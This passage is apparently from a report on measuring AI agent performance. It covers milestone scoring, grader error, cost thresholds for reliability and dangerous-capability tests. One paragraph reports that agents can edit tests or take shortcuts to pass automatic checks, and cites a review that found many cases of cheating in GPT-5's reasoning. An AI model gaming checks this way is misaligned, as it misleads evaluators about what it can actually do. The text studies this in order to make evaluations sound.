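Another way to give partial credit is to divide the task into milestones and score each one. The resulting score should not be read as a success rate, because an agent that always completes the first four steps of a five-step task but never the fifth would earn 80% of the credit without ever finishing the task. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project and rejected them, because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

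Milestones can, however, help testers estimate a very low success rate. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of completing each. It will finish the task once in 400 attempts on average, so 100 full attempts will probably produce no successes. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at the first step, and 100 at the second starting from a completed first step, each step should yield about five successes. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 1 in 400, with far less random error. The tester can do this instead of repeating the full task until the agent succeeds, which is slow when each attempt takes hours.

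The multiplication assumes that the agent can finish only by passing every milestone in order. Real tasks often have other routes. Suppose the agent learns in the first step which of 12 accounts to use, and it completes that step 10% of the time and always completes the second. The milestone estimate is 10%. But an agent that fails the first step can still pick an account at random, which adds 7.5 percentage points (90%/12) and brings the true rate to 17.5%. It could also find the account in some way that the tester hadn't thought of.

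Researchers have checked this on ten agent tasks whose steps were designed to be sequential. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the measured success rates well. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were generally too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the measured rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Such underestimates are a serious weakness in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker won't care whether the agent followed the expected route.

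Milestone estimates can also be too high. On one of the ten tasks, only seven runs in 100 passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor starting points for the second. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, though the agent finished the task 1% of the time.

### Checking that a success is genuine

Guessing can't explain a success on these tasks, so the main alternatives to ability are grader error and a shortcut by the agent. Both matter most when scores are low. If evaluators wrongly accepted 1% of failed projects, about two of Manus's six successes would be errors. Mazeika and colleagues therefore audited every piece of work the evaluators had accepted. This audit is more reassuring than the evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94%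 of the time.

Agents can also satisfy an automatic check without doing the task. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR now searches runs for signs of cheating, automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before the scores are final. A shortcut that the checker misses would count as a success in every run, so consistent success doesn't rule out cheating.

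Luck can still produce apparent success when the task is to improve a measurement that varies randomly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random variation in the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The tester has to measure the fastest version again, just as they would retest the best of many prompts.

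Graders can also fail an agent that succeeded. On the simulated phone, the checker sometimes failed an agent for an extra action that the agent had already corrected, even though the final state was right. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 10% of Opus's shortfall outside English to checker errors.

### How much reliability is enough

Nobody can say whether a 79% success rate is good enough without knowing what happens in the other 21% of cases. Suppose a success is worth V and an undetected failure costs L. Using the agent without checking its work pays off only if

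p > L / (V + L)

If an agent saves $5 on each invoice it pays correctly and costs $495 on each one it gets wrong, it has to be right more than 99% of the time to save money overall. If the user also needs ten tasks done in a row, the all-run score is much more relevant than the success rate on a single run.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if checking its work is cheap and reliable. If an attempt and its check together cost $1 and a correct result is worth $50, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time is profitable. The user can discard the failures and try again, so the any-run score is the relevant one.

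In many dangerous tasks, too, an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. By the rule of three, an agent that fails all 100 test attempts could still have a 3% success rate, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A success rate far too low for an accounting tool could therefore be alarming in a tool for breaking into computers.

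But a rare success isn't always enough to cause harm. If a failed attempt alerts the victim or uses up scarce materials, the attacker may get only one try and will need a high success rate. Repeated attempts also don't help with tasks the agent always fails, like many of the 19 that Opus never completed. Evaluators need to know the average success rate, how the attempts depend on each other, and whether the attacker could recognise a success.

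If these thresholds were built into the meaning of "capability", so that an agent can do a dangerous task if it ever succeeds and a useful one if it always does, the verdict would depend on the number of attempts. Under the first rule, even the random model UNIFORM would count as capable of almost any dangerous task, given enough attempts. Under the second, an agent with a 99% success rate would probably be judged incapable after 100 attempts, because it has only a 37% chance of succeeding every time. Most human professionals would also be judged incapable if they were tested for long enough.

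Harding and Sharadin's definition avoids both extremes by requiring reliable success, and they let the degree of reliability vary with the ability. That is sensible when the task itself sets the standard, but awkward when only the consequences differ. An agent that finds a certain kind of security flaw in one program out of fifty does the same work whether the person who asked owns the program or wants to attack it. It would be odd to say that the agent can find such flaws for the attacker but not for the owner, when the two disagree only about whether a 2% success rate is enough.
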